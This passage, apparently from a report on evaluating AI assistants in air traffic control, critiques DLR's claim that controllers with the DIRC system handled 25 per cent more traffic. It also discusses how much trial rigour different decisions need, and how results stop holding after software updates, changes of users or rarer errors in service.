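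### How much rigour a decision needs

In *"Minimum Necessary Rigor" in empirically evaluating human–AI work systems*, Klein, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) argue that evaluators already demand too much and that testing has to be efficient as well as effective. They accept that evaluators need convincing evidence that a system is learnable, usable and useful. But they call it "unnecessary rigor" to require a long series of large experiments with complex designs to test a prototype, or to impose laboratory constraints that don't suit this work.

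Paskov and colleagues interviewed researchers who had worked on 16 studies of how language models affect human performance, with a median of 110 participants and nearly 5,000 in the largest. The researchers described problems with relying on trial results, many of them unrelated to sample size. One noticed during planning that a model had begun refusing requests it used to accept, and could no longer access the earlier version. Another studied law students because practising lawyers cost too much. A third warned that people who had never used such a system might gain little from it now and much more after six months.

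Researchers also had trouble deciding what a negative result meant. They have to narrow a study to a few ways of doing a task, and one pointed out that finding no effect with one way doesn't rule out an effect with the others. This matters for safety claims because a conflict assistant that causes no trouble with converging aircraft may still cause some when a pilot misunderstands an instruction.

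The two positions suit different decisions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Klein and colleagues are right about decisions that are easy to reverse. If three of five controllers overlook the button that rejects advice, the designers should move it, and calculating a confidence interval first would only delay the change. The same is true when a developer is choosing between two prototypes and will test the chosen one again.

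The researchers' concerns matter more when someone will rely on the size of an effect, or on the absence of harm, to make a decision that can't easily be undone. For example, an air traffic control centre might assign one controller to a sector instead of two because a trial found no loss of performance. The centre would need a trial with the right comparison, users like its own staff, a fixed version of the software, and enough data to rule out a loss of performance it couldn't accept.

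Planners should also consider which precautions take up controllers' time. Randomising the order of sessions, freezing the software and hiding the condition from graders take no extra time from the twelve controllers, so there is little reason to omit them, even from a prototype test that can do without hundreds of decisions. Adding participants doesn't compensate for omitting them. If the model changed halfway through a trial with 5,000 people, the result would be precise, but it would be unclear what had been measured.

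### The claim of 25 per cent more traffic

An announcement about air traffic control shows how much a reader has to find out before using a headline result. In *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (June 2026), the German Aerospace Center (DLR) reported its simulations in which human controllers worked with a "digital air traffic controller" called DIRC. Together they handled up to 25 per cent more traffic than the current maximum for the sector. DIRC carries out some tasks itself, so it is more than an assistant in this report's sense.

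The announcement gives neither the number of controllers nor any measure of safety. DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* adds that the controllers were European and that they safely and efficiently handled up to 125 per cent of "declared sector capacity", but it also gives no count of controllers, runs or losses of separation. Bruder (2024), the project's scientific lead, presented plans for a study with controllers in autumn 2025, and that study is probably the source of the figure.

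The words "up to" matter too, because they may mean either that the researchers set 125 per cent as their heaviest traffic or that the best run reached it. If the average run had reached 110 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10 points between runs, the best of twelve runs would typically have reached about 126. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations* omits "up to" from its highlights, which state that DIRC can manage 25 per cent more traffic, but keeps DLR's wording in the article itself.

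The trial compared the controllers' performance with declared capacity, a planning limit on the number of aircraft that a sector may accept in a given period. Two experienced controllers without DIRC might also manage 125 per cent of that limit for an hour in a simulator, where nobody is in danger. The trial didn't include such a team, so readers can't tell how much of the extra traffic was due to DIRC.

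#### What DLR's earlier trials found

DLR's two earlier trials give some idea of the evidence a small trial is likely to produce. They tested a related idea, in which one controller with software tools replaces the usual two. Hunger and colleagues ran the first in 2023 with seven controllers from Germany and Austria. Six took part in pairs, and an expert partnered the seventh. They worked at 40 and 80 per cent of the sector's declared capacity, and 47 minutes of traffic were analysed from each run.

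| DLR's 2023 simulation | Runs | Losses of separation |
|---|---|---|
| Two controllers, 40% of capacity | 4 | 1 |
| Two controllers, 80% of capacity | 7 | 6 |
| One controller with tools, 40% of capacity | 7 | 0 |
| One controller with tools, 80% of capacity | 7 | 0 |

Hunger and colleagues call the absence of losses with one controller "not significant but remarkable", but still conclude that the concept increased safety in this validation. The result is encouraging but doesn't support that conclusion. The 14 runs without a loss came from only seven people and cover 11 hours. Even if the runs were independent, they would be compatible with a loss about every 3.7 hours.

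Besides staffing and tools, the two arrangements differed in how controllers communicated with pilots. The single controller could send common instructions to every aircraft as text, while the pairs had to speak to pilots. In the heavier traffic, speaking took 22 per cent of the run with two controllers and 2 per cent with one. Text messages alone might explain much of the difference, and a pair who had them might have done just as well.

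The simulation may still support a relative judgement, but its loss rates also can't predict those in operation. The pairs had six losses in seven runs, or about one every 55 minutes, at only 80 per cent of capacity. No real sector could operate like that. The controllers didn't know the sector, and the people playing pilots and neighbouring controllers deliberately didn't point out problems that they would have pointed out in real life. Hunger and colleagues say that the findings can't be extrapolated to 100 per cent of capacity.

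*The Impact of Single Controller Operation vs. Dual-Operator Setups on Workload* (Hunger and Materne, 2025) describes the second trial, in which twelve controllers worked at two traffic levels above 80 per cent of capacity, both in pairs and alone with tools. Workload ratings did not differ significantly. But controllers working alone took significantly longer to respond when prompted for a rating, which may mean that they had less attention to spare. In the first trial, controllers working alone had responded faster than pairs. Hunger and Materne's catalogue entry for the conference talk mentions the similar ratings but not the slower responses.

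#### What a centre could conclude

DLR's announcement supports the claim that people and DIRC can share a busy simulated sector, which makes the idea worth testing further, but it doesn't justify raising any sector's traffic limit. To justify that, researchers would have to run human pairs and mixed teams at both 100 and 125 per cent of capacity, give both the same text messaging, and publish every loss of separation and the smallest margins. Even if 30 runs at 125 per cent produced no loss of separation, the true rate could still be nearly 10 per cent of runs.

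They would also have to switch DIRC off in the middle of a run. Hunger and colleagues cite an assumption that a second controller raises a sector's capacity by 60 per cent, so one alone could handle 62.5 per cent of the pair's limit. If DIRC failed at 125 per cent of that limit, a controller left alone would face twice the traffic that one person can handle.

### When a result stops applying

Even a sound result applies only to the assistant, users and conditions that the trial tested, and all of these change once an assistant is in service.

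A software update can change the advice without changing anything else on the screen. The centre should therefore record the exact version that the controllers used and get the supplier's agreement to announce every change. It can then replay recorded traffic through the old and new versions and compare their advice. This takes no controllers' time, so the centre can test thousands of situations. If it tested only the sixteen trial scenarios and found no difference, the advice could still differ in up to 17 per cent of other situations. Finding no difference in 3,000 varied situations would lower that limit to 0.1 per cent. Where the advice does differ, experienced controllers should judge whether the new errors are harder to notice. If they are, the centre needs new sessions with operators.

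A change of users can matter as much. The controllers in DLR's 2023 trial were all men, with an average age of 31 and an average of less than nine years in the job. A centre with many older controllers, or one that handles traffic near an airport, can't assume the same result. The problem is greater for language models, because people's skill with them varies widely and is still changing. A centre could start by testing a few of its own controllers on some of the trial's scenarios. If their results differ sharply from the original group's, the centre should not rely on the earlier trial, but similar results from four or five people would be only mildly reassuring.

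A trial's finding can also stop holding if errors become rarer in service. Suppose the invented assistant is wrong in 2 per cent of real cases instead of 25. If controllers treated its advice as they did in the trial, their average gain would be 18.5 points. If they instead checked so little that wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 60 points rather than 25, the average gain would fall only to 17.8, which nobody would notice in monthly figures. But controllers would then be right in just 7 per cent of the cases where the assistant is wrong, compared with 67 per cent if they worked alone. The centre has to look at those cases separately, and it may need to plant occasional errors in simulator training to have enough of them.

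Months of use can change how operators treat the assistant's advice and how well they work without it, and the invented trial measured neither. The centre could repeat a short unassisted session at each controller's regular simulator check and compare the results with those from before it introduced the assistant.

Live operation produces more decisions than a simulator trial can. At 100 assisted decisions a day, a centre would pass 3,000 in a month, although most would concern easy traffic and many would come from the same people. The centre could begin by running the assistant without showing controllers its advice, then comparing that advice with what they did. It could then introduce the assistant in quiet hours, with a second controller watching, and extend its use if the margins between aircraft don't shrink. Before the first live session, the centre should write down which events will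 lead it to suspend the assistant, such as one loss of separation after a controller followed wrong advice, and who has the authority to switch it off.
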